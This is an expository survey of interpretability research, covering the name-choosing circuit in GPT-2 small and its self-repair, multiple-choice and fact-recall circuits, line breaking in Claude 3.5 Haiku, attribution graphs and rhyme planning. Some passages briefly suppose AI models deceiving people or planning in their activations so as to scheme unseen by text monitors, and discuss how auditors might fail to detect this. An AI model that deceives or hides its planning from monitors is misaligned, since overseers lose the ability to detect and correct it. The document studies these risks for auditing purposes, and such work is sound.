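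The larger circuit did better on completeness, except when tested against deliberately chosen sets of heads. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or a whole class, from both the circuit and the full model, the two had similar logit differences. But when they searched for sets that would make the two differ most, some produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues couldn't say why they mattered. The simpler circuit did about equally badly on this test. On minimality, every head contributed at least 1 percent of the original logit difference once the right set of other heads was removed, though many contributed little more.

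They also left parts of the mechanism unexplained, including why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and how the induction heads' output comes to work as a pointer. They left the MLP blocks switched on throughout. Removing any one block after the first did little harm, but removing all of those blocks together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so they must contribute something.

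If the model finds the answer by looking for a repeated name, as the circuit suggests, then repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence about Mary having a good day between the one that introduces the pair and the one in which John hands something over. Both names now appeared twice, and the model preferred "John" 23 percent of the time. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead, the model preferred "John" only 0.4 percent of the time. But the circuit doesn't account for the errors. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit by itself on similar sentences. The circuit chose the right name almost every time, while the full model was right about 89 percent of the time when the right name appeared twice, so something outside the circuit's 26 heads was causing the errors.

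### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent because other heads took over. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest effect after the removal and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight had behaved much like weak name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored "John".

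This is called self-repair, and it makes ablation hard to interpret. A small drop after removing a component may mean that the component does nothing, or that it does a great deal and later components compensated for its loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair by comparing how much a head adds directly to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair across several model sizes and families, on general text as well as on templates. It was incomplete and very uneven. The same head might be almost fully replaced on one token and hardly at all on the next, and sometimes the model did better without it.

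Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so might teach it to cope with damage. That can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same compensation in models trained without it.

The negative name movers, which had seemed to work against the model's own answer, are part of the explanation. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's score. In "All's fair in love and", for instance, it counteracts the tendency to repeat "love", which leaves more probability for "war". When they deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9 percent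 of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head lowers the score of "Mary" because the name movers have raised it. Removing the name movers leaves less to suppress, so the score partly recovers. The two negative heads account for 39 percent of the self-repair in the name task. The backup heads instead attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, and McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain how.

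Some self-repair may happen without any component taking over the removed head's job. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division magnifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this. They also found that the backup heads sometimes copy names in general text even when nothing has been removed, so the label "backup" fits their role in the templates better than their general behavior. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), whose tests included the name movers, likewise argues that compensation is already present before ablation and that ablation only reveals it.

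How much this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding whether each head belongs in it. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they should still stand out after partial repair. Finding the backups is harder. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one alone, and a documented backup outranked another randomly chosen head only 60 percent of the time (chance would be 50). When the name movers had already been removed, that rose to 94 percent. But this requires knowing which heads to remove first. An auditor who switched off a suspected mechanism for deception and saw no change in behavior would have the same difficulty finding backups, without a list of the primary heads.

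### A score that depends on the test

The 87 percent figure comes from one of several reasonable ways to run the experiment. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated it with small changes, some of which gave scores below zero. The score fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only outside the positions the circuit specifies, and when they replaced average activations with activations from a single three-name sentence. It rose when they ablated connections between heads instead of whole heads. That version is the closest match to the circuit Wang and colleagues described, yet its median score was well above 100 percent, which means the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

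Even the order of averaging and dividing affected the circuit's score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging each first and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100 percent. Dividing first gives 75 percent and 200 percent, which average to 137.5 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which hides the variation between sentences. Miller and colleagues found that scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent.

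More careful measurement can't fully solve this, because the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit must perform. Setting activations to zero removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit that passes this test must include the components that supply it. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Miller and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform.

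Recent results still depend on which activations are used. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored the same 26 heads at 96 percent with average activations and 64 percent with activations from three-name sentences. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits for a different task that worked with activations from corrupted prompts but scored zero with averages. The size of the circuit also depends on how sufficiency is defined. Three of the four S-inhibition heads are enough for the name task under the definition in *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026).

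### Necklaces, bones and keys

Averages can also hide particular sentences on which the circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the worst cases. They paired each of 1,000 ordinary sentences with each of 1,000 sentences that supplied replacement activations. They then measured the difference between the circuit's probabilities and the model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The average over the million pairs was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, and the paper suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a sentence sounds romantic. This test was harsher than Wang and colleagues' because it compared probabilities for the whole vocabulary and the replacement activations could come from a sentence about a different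 object. But under the same test, a circuit for completing a range of years matched the model much more closely, with an average of 2.09 and a worst case of 5.31.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of their 100,000 sentences. With activations outside the circuit replaced by averages, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5 percent of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2 percent of those it got wrong. On the rest of the model's errors, the circuit picked the correct name. Circuits found by two automatic search methods reproduced even fewer of the errors, between 11 and 12 percent. A third method found a circuit of 6,498 connections that reproduced 41.7 percent.

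Zhang and colleagues then searched for what was missing. Adding back 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of reproduced errors from 14.2 to 75.1 percent on new sentences, but lowered agreement on the sentences the model got right by 0.41 percentage points. They traced the 137 errors this recovered. In "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the answer should be "Sara". The added heads carry information about the bone, which changes what the S-inhibition heads read about the repeated name, so the name movers copy "Courtney". When they replaced the information about the object with information from a version of the same sentence about a snack, the right name came back in 107 of the 137 cases.

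Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, asked whether features inside the model could predict its errors, without tracing a circuit. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features. Of 24,576 features in one layer, the one most strongly associated with failure was labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences, but on only 19 of the other 255.

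Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested the idea that a confusion with encryption keys disrupts the choice of name, and found no support for it. When they deleted the feature, accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. When they repeated the audit with five random sets of sentences, "the keys" caused trouble every time, but this feature ranked first only once. The features also added no predictive power. A simple classifier ranked a random failure above a random success about 93 percent of the time, whether it used the raw activations or the 100 best features.

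Their failures differ somewhat from the errors Zhang and colleagues studied. They counted a success only if the first word the model wrote was the right name, which put the model's accuracy at 79.7 percent instead of 99.3. "The keys to" often continues with something like "the car", so some of the failures may not have involved a wrong name.

Still, the object matters in all three studies, and the published explanation mentions only names. An auditor would care more about this gap than about the average score, because an auditor needs to explain the model's errors. On most of those errors, the circuit gives the correct answer instead of the model's wrong one.

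### What other researchers reused

Other researchers took up the three criteria and also used path patching to trace connections between heads. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), for instance, adapted the criteria to a study of addition with an extra one added to every answer. The task of choosing the right name became a standard test for new methods, partly because researchers can compare their results with a published list of heads. They have since studied the task in other models, including the five that *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined alongside GPT-2 small. The circuit is now so well known that GPT-5 can describe it from memory, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows.

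Some of the heads turned out to be examples of more general types. Wang and colleagues had studied many heads on one kind of text, and could only speculate that the negative name movers helped the model hedge its predictions. McDougall and colleagues later studied a single head on all kinds of text and found that copy suppression explains both the negative name movers and a kind of head that earlier researchers had noticed on repeated random text. They also saw signs of copy suppression in other models.

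All 15 templates introduce exactly two people and repeat one of their names before the blank. The study therefore doesn't explain how GPT-2 small picks a name when a third person is present, when the second mention of John is "he", or when the story runs over several paragraphs. Wang and colleagues encountered this limit in the sentences that repeat both names, where the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis had not covered.

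## Multiple choice, factual recall and line breaking in larger models

Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 5,120 attention heads to GPT-2 small's 144, and about 600 times as many parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues tested whether the methods of the name study would still work on a model of that size. Two later projects took on problems that were harder in other ways. One tried to explain how a model retrieves memorized facts, and the other studied line breaking, a skill that a commercial model had learned from ordinary text.

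### How Chinchilla picks a letter

Lieberum and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with about 16,000 questions, in six subjects that Chinchilla did well on. To answer, a model has to identify the right option and then give its letter. The researchers studied only the second step, which smaller models seemed unable to do. A version with 7 billion parameters scored 26 percent, about chance, when it had to give the letter, and 32 percent when the researchers scored the text of the options instead. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68 percent with letters and 65 percent with text.

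The researchers calculated how much each component directly raised the correct letter's logit. Forty-five components, 32 heads and 13 MLP blocks, accounted for 80 percent of the total positive effect. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 with those from a question with a different correct answer, Chinchilla mostly switched to that question's letter. They sorted most of the heads into four groups by where the heads attended, then found a fifth group by working backward from the correct-letter heads.

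| Group | Where the heads attend | Likely role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-letter | The letter of the right answer | Copy that letter to the output |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally | Unclear |
| Single-letter | Mostly one fixed letter | Unclear |
| Amplification | The last few tokens | Strengthen information already present |
| Content-gatherer | The end of the right answer's text | Direct the correct-letter heads |

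The content-gatherers first bring information about the right option to the end of the prompt. The correct-letter heads use this information to form a query that matches the right letter, and then copy that letter. This order is a little surprising, because one might expect the model to copy each letter forward to its option and read it from there. The letter B comes before the text of option B, and each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "B" can't contain information about whether that text is right.

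To find out what the correct-letter heads read, the researchers collected the heads' queries and keys on 1,024 questions, subtracted the averages, and kept only the three directions that captured the most variation. The heads worked as well with these three directions as with the full queries and keys. In the most influential head, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed toward the corner for the correct letter. Four points never need more than three dimensions once their average is subtracted, which makes it less surprising that three directions were enough.

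Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three directions stood for "Nth item in a list", in which case the particular letters shouldn't matter. Removing the introductory sentence or changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference. But when they relabeled the options with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, patching the heads' attention recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The directions apparently combined a general representation of list position with something specific to A, B, C and D, possibly because Chinchilla had seen far more lists with those labels in training.

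The researchers summarized a correct-letter head in a few lines of code, with a variable for each item's number. They warned that the variable's name was only approximately right, and that the details it left out would probably matter for odd inputs, such as options labeled 1, 2, C and D.

It was also unclear why, on questions where B was right, patching almost any one of the 45 components by itself lowered the right letter's score. The study did not cover how the content-gatherers find the right option, which is the step where the model would use its knowledge. Largely the same heads were responsible on made-up questions that required no knowledge, though. Localization had worked on a model of this size, but explaining what the heads represented had gone less well, and Lieberum and colleagues thought the field as a whole had made slower progress on such explanations.

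### What Pythia does with "Michael Jordan"

In *Fact Finding*, five posts published in December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how a model retrieves facts it has learned. They used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The 1,500 athletes they used all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent for each.

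They chose factual recall because they expected to find superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Earlier circuit studies had mostly relied on a few attention heads producing most of the behavior, and few methods existed for analyzing computations spread across thousands of neurons.

Localization went well. In its second post, Google DeepMind divided the process into three stages:

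1. Attention heads in the first two layers bring the tokens of the name together at its last token.
2. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 turn the combined name into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport.
3. Later heads, mainly head 20 in layer 16, move the sport to the end of the prompt.

The researchers then removed as much of the model as they could. Replacing everything from layer 16 onward with a classifier built from that head's weights lowered accuracy only from 100 to 98 percent. They also deleted the text before the name and replaced the outputs of the attention heads from layer 2 onward with their averages. Reading the sport after layer 6 still gave 85 percent accuracy. For two-token names, even the first stage did little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. This left a stack of five MLP blocks, with about 50,000 neurons,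 that received the sum of two vectors and produced one of three answers.

### Two explanations that failed

These blocks can't just add up evidence from each name. Suppose every first name and surname contributed some number of points toward "basketball". If Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both scored above the threshold, then Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan would have to score above it too, because the two pairs have the same total. The network needs something that responds to the combination, and a single neuron can do that:

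ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

Each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, so the result is 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise.

The simplest hypothesis was that many neurons of roughly this kind work side by side. Each would recognize certain athletes and add everything the model knows about them. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this idea in the third post, and all three failed:

- If the neurons work side by side, the blocks shouldn't need each other's outputs. But cutting the connections between blocks, especially those from the first one, hurt performance significantly.
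- If a neuron recognizes an athlete, it should matter for every fact about that athlete. The researchers tested nine facts about Michael Jordan, and the neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not the ones that mattered for another.
- The neurons that affect the answer directly should be the ones that combine the two names.

For the third test, they measured how much a neuron's response to the full name exceeds what the separate names would predict:

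E(Michael Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) − E(other first name, Jordan) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation. A neuron that only adds gets zero, and one that responds only to the combination gets 1. In the median neuron, just 23 percent of this excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear function. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers had done much of the combining.

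The second hypothesis, "hash and lookup", was that the earlier layers scramble each name into a code that doesn't resemble the code of any other name, even one that shares a first name or surname. Later layers could then match codes to sports without confusing Michael Jordan with Michael Duncan.

The blocks produced larger outputs for famous names than for unknown ones, but pure scrambling would treat both alike. A probe could also read the sport more and more accurately from layer to layer, while under pure scrambling the sport would be unreadable until the lookup began. However, most of the blocks went 60 to 70 percent of the way toward removing the additive structure of the names, and the probe improved most between layers 4 and 5. The strict version of the hypothesis was wrong. A looser version, with some scrambling and some lookup in the same layers, might be right, but the team struggled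 to find an experiment that could refute it.

They did find one neuron with a recognizable role, in layer 5, that was more active for baseball players. Its activation was higher for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89 percent of the time. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of the neuron's effect was to strengthen a baseball signal that was already there, so finding it doesn't explain where that signal came from. The neuron was also active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping".

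### Why a memorized fact may have no steps

The team essentially gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. In the fourth post, Google DeepMind argued that the failure may be due to the task itself. In a task of pure memorization, no example helps with any other. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers, for instance, doesn't help anyone work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

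An intermediate step in a circuit usually stands for a property that many inputs share and that helps determine the answer, such as "this name has appeared before". A pure memorization task has no such properties, apart from the answer itself. For example, a neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and some other number for each remaining athlete. A list of these numbers would describe the neuron exactly, but it would be another lookup table. The network adds up thousands of these tables to give the right sport the highest score, and there may be no shorter explanation of why that sport wins. Compact proofs would face the same obstacle, because a short proof needs a pattern that covers many names at once.

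The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't establish it. Recalling an athlete's sport isn't pure memorization, since a surname alone gives some clue. Many facts also mix rules with exceptions, as English plurals do with "cats" and "children", and the rule could be explainable even if the exceptions aren't. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledged that 1,500 facts were few compared with the number of neurons, so the data left much undetermined.

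More recent work builds fact-storing blocks instead of taking trained ones apart. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), earlier accounts couldn't explain how language models store facts as efficiently as information theory allows. The paper gives a formula for writing a set of facts directly into the weights of an MLP block, without training. The number of weights needed for F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is the best possible rate. Hazy Research's summary of this work, *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), puts the constructed blocks' capacity within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained ones. The construction shows one way a block could store facts, but Pythia may store them differently.

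In 2023, *Fact Finding* recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector of known attributes, so that researchers could study how later layers use those attributes. The team counted its failure as meaningful evidence against reverse engineering everything in a model, but thought interpretability could be useful without going that far.

### When Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks a line

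Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width. A model that continues such a text has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. People can see when they are running out of room, but a model receives only a list of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each contains. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, does this.

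In the main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has 42, which leaves room for 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 10 with its space and period, so Haiku should start a new line. To do this, it has to track the number of characters in the current line, the line width, the difference between the two, and the length of a word it hasn't written yet. The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku usually broke lines in the right places by the third line.

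The researchers first used only probes and patching, and made little progress. For example, they hadn't realized that the model represents position and line width separately, and had trained probes on a mixture of the two. They then switched to features and drew an attribution graph for the aluminum example, which contained features for the position in the line, the width of the previous line and the distance from the edge. Ten features tracked the position. One might be active from 35 to 55 characters and the next from 45 to 65.

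Because neighboring features overlapped, Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the features marked points along something continuous. They averaged the residual stream over many tokens at each position from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among them. Mathematicians call such a curve a one-dimensional manifold because a single number specifies any point on it.

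A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps neighboring counts distinct without making any of the vectors much longer than the others. A straight line would be simpler, but 150 points on it would either be too close together to tell apart or extend to enormous values. Giving every count its own dimension would use up too much of the residual stream.

Several attention heads build the curve together. Each head in the first layer roughly estimates the character count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects the estimate if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Five of these heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding the important heads in the second layer, for a total of 11 heads, raises the R² to 0.97.

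### Comparing two curves

Haiku represents the line width on a similar curve, at the tokens that end each line. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two. A simplified version on an ordinary circle shows the idea. Let each character be 2 degrees, so that a count of 42 is at 84 degrees and a width of 50 is at 100. Suppose a head's weights turn the count forward by 10 degrees, or five characters, before comparing it with the width. For a count i and a width k, the match is

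cos(2° × (k − i − 5))

The match rises from 0.64 at 20 characters to 0.99 at 42, and reaches its maximum of 1 at 45, with five characters left. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when the edge is near, and the same weights work for other widths. This is similar to modular addition, where a cosine peaks at the right answer. If the model stored the count and the width as two plain numbers, their product would keep growing with the count and would not peak near the edge.

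Haiku uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left in the line as with 17. The sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter. Gurnee and colleagues found one of these heads first and correctly predicted that there had to be others.

The final comparison is simple because the model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a true line break above another token 91 percent of the time. The errors came partly from the simplified boundary and partly from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

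### Changing the count

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, the researchers deleted the subspace that contains it and, as a comparison, deleted random directions. Deleting the curve's subspace raised the loss sharply where the next token was a line break and hardly changed it elsewhere.

They also edited the count directly. In the aluminum example they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another:

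new activation = old activation − average(42) + average(c)

They did this in three early layers, at the last two tokens, and by choosing c they could change whether Haiku broke the line. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to do this. The same kind of edit also worked on the representation of characters remaining.

The third test began with the observation that the heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attended to the symbols "@@" instead. These symbols mark the start of a section in listings of changes to source code, where counting from them can make sense. If the account of the heads was right, "@@" in ordinary prose should disturb the count. When the researchers inserted it into the aluminum example without changing the length of the line, Haiku no longer predicted the line break properly. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, most had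 a moderate effect and left the line break as the top prediction. The few that badly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code, and strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

Here the researchers used their account of the mechanism to find a new way to make the model fail, which is something an auditor would want an explanation to make possible. But Gurnee and colleagues didn't work out how Haiku determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, how it handles uncertainty about its count, or what happens when the next word consists of several tokens.

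In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech repeated the set-up on four open models, from Pythia with 410 million parameters to Gemma 2 with 9 billion. They found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* (2026) followed a small transformer through training on lines of one fixed width. The counting curve appeared at about the time the network began to predict breaks accurately. Deleting the subspace had no effect early in training but began to have one as the curve formed.

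### Size, tools or the kind of computation

Model size doesn't explain why factual recall was the case that failed. Pythia 2.8B is one twenty-fifth the size of Chinchilla, and the researchers had narrowed the problem to five of its MLP blocks. A large model has more components to search and takes more computing power to run, but a narrow behavior may still depend on a small part of it. Even a Pythia model with 70 million parameters can learn to break lines.

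Better tools helped. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they could have understood line breaking without features, which gave them candidates before they knew what to look for. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and their roles became clear only on artificial text in which the researchers controlled the line width.

The *Fact Finding* team hadn't tried sparse autoencoders, which might have taken them further, though they doubted it. They expected an autoencoder to find features for "first name is Michael" and "plays basketball", and perhaps one for Michael Jordan himself, but not to show how the weights get from the name to the sport.

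The kind of computation seems to matter most. Line breaking follows a rule, so researchers can calculate the correct count and width at every token and compare them with the activations. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that mechanisms are cleanest for tasks that are common in training and that the model does consistently well. Chinchilla's letter heads are consistent with this. Choosing an option also follows a rule, but Lieberum and colleagues thought multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data, and the heads' representation of "Nth item" was only partly general. Doing a task well isn't enough to make its mechanism clean, though. Pythia named the correct sport for every athlete in the study, because the researchers had selected athletes for whom it did so.

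Evidence for the distinction also comes from outside circuit analysis. *Understanding memorization via loss curvature*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how slightly shifting a model's weights in different directions affects its loss. Directions that affect only a few examples tend to hold memorized content, while those that affect many tend to involve shared machinery, such as the mechanisms for attention and reasoning. Goodfire used this difference to suppress memorized text.

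A model that deceives someone would probably look up facts and then use them. Nanda and colleagues expected most of the computation that matters for safety to happen after the lookup, in the middle and later layers. If so, auditors can often leave the lookup unexplained. The later steps may still be much harder to study than line breaking. Gurnee and colleagues could assign a number to every position in a line, and they caution that their geometric approach takes a lot of researcher time and becomes difficult for concepts that can't be described with numbers.

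## Planning in a rhyming language model and a puzzle-solving network

Planning means settling on a later result and then choosing earlier steps that lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that a model that could plan in its activations alone might scheme without alerting anyone who monitors the text it writes. Researchers have studied this kind of planning closely in two very different systems. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they traced how the model arrives at a rhyme, one prompt at a time. In a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, they read much of the planning procedure directly from the weights.

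### Building an attribution graph

The rhyme study used attribution graphs, the same kind of diagram that later helped with line breaking. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. To get around superposition, researchers first train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks using features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated output of that layer's block and all later ones. If x is the residual stream, a the activations of the features and ŷ the imitated output, then for layer l:

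aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗxₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

E and D are learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the gap between the imitated and real outputs and penalizes having many features active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

Replacing the MLP blocks with the features gives a replacement model that copies the original imperfectly. In tests on a smaller 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's only half the time. To study one prompt, researchers therefore correct the copy by adding "error nodes", which supply the difference between the real and imitated outputs. They also freeze the attention weights and the divisors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's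 output on that prompt, but it may compute that output by a different mechanism.

With these values frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of the source feature s, and wₛₜ is the combined weight of all the direct routes from s to t. A feature's activation before the threshold is the sum of the influences that reach it. For example, if three sources contribute 3, 2 and −1, the sum is 4.

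Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A program estimates how much each node influences the output over all paths and removes the weakest nodes. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten but loses about 20 percent of the behavior explained. Researchers then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar ones by hand.

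The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which researchers test by intervening on that model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew a graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with how much ablating one feature changed the other, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions were fairly good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers, so a long chain in a graph is less certain than any single link.

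### A rabbit before the line begins

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break after the first line, where features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end.

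To test whether the location mattered, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature, one token at a time. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. They then drew a graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features were also active there and promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". With the "rabbit" features suppressed, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The planned word therefore influenced the words before it as well as the ending.

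The researchers also injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. With "rabbit" injected after a line ending in "gentle light", Haiku wrote about "a lone white rabbit" instead of "the peaceful night", and lost the rhyme. These results show that a feature for a planned word can direct a whole line, but they don't measure how often Haiku uses one without interference. Such features appeared in only about half the poems studied. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked a feature for the word.

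### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the missing computation is in the error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no traceable inputs. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Haiku for a program to search for passwords, and Haiku refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal.

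Freezing attention also hides how the model selects which earlier words to attend to. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. In multiple-choice questions, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the position of option B but doesn't show how the model recognized that option as correct. In the rhyme case, the graph shows information passing from the line break to later words but not how the attention heads select the line break.

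The graphs also show only active features, although a response can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. One cross-layer feature can stand in for a computation that spans several layers, so a graph may show fewer steps than the model takes. On a prompt about Copenhagen, transcoders trained separately for each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features repeatedly strengthening each other, which the cross-layer version did not show.

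### Rhymes in open models

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's activations, so they have looked for similar plans in open models. Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that an internal representation of a word causes the model to produce that word later. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation causes the model to choose the preceding words so that the word fits. Reading a future word from the activations isn't enough, because a probe could also predict the later output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and such a model doesn't need to plan.

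The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows. Qwen-3 with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Suppressing them made "an" less likely, and strengthening them corrected many of the errors made by the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Most of the effect went through other features that promote "a" or "an", so a chance similarity between the vectors for "accountant" and "an" doesn't fully explain it.

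When writing couplets, the same models mostly improvised. As the second line neared its end, features for that position directed attention back to the first line, which retrieved the rhyme sound. Changing the sound features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time in the larger models, so there was some forward planning. But the words the models wrote after this change didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. Backward planning was weak at best, except in a few short phrases such as "in the night".

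Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*, finding signs of planning in all 23 models they tested, which had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged the activations over lines ending in one sound and subtracted the average for the other. They multiplied the difference by 1.5 to get a steering vector, which they added at a single token. To test backward planning, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one.

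Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering "pain" toward the sound of "sick" at the last word is much like changing the word, so even a model that didn't plan ahead and looked back for the rhyme only when it needed one would respond the same way. The missing-word test is better evidence because it concerns the words before the rhyme. But it differs from Hanna and Ameisen's test, and the two results leave it unclear how much small models plan.

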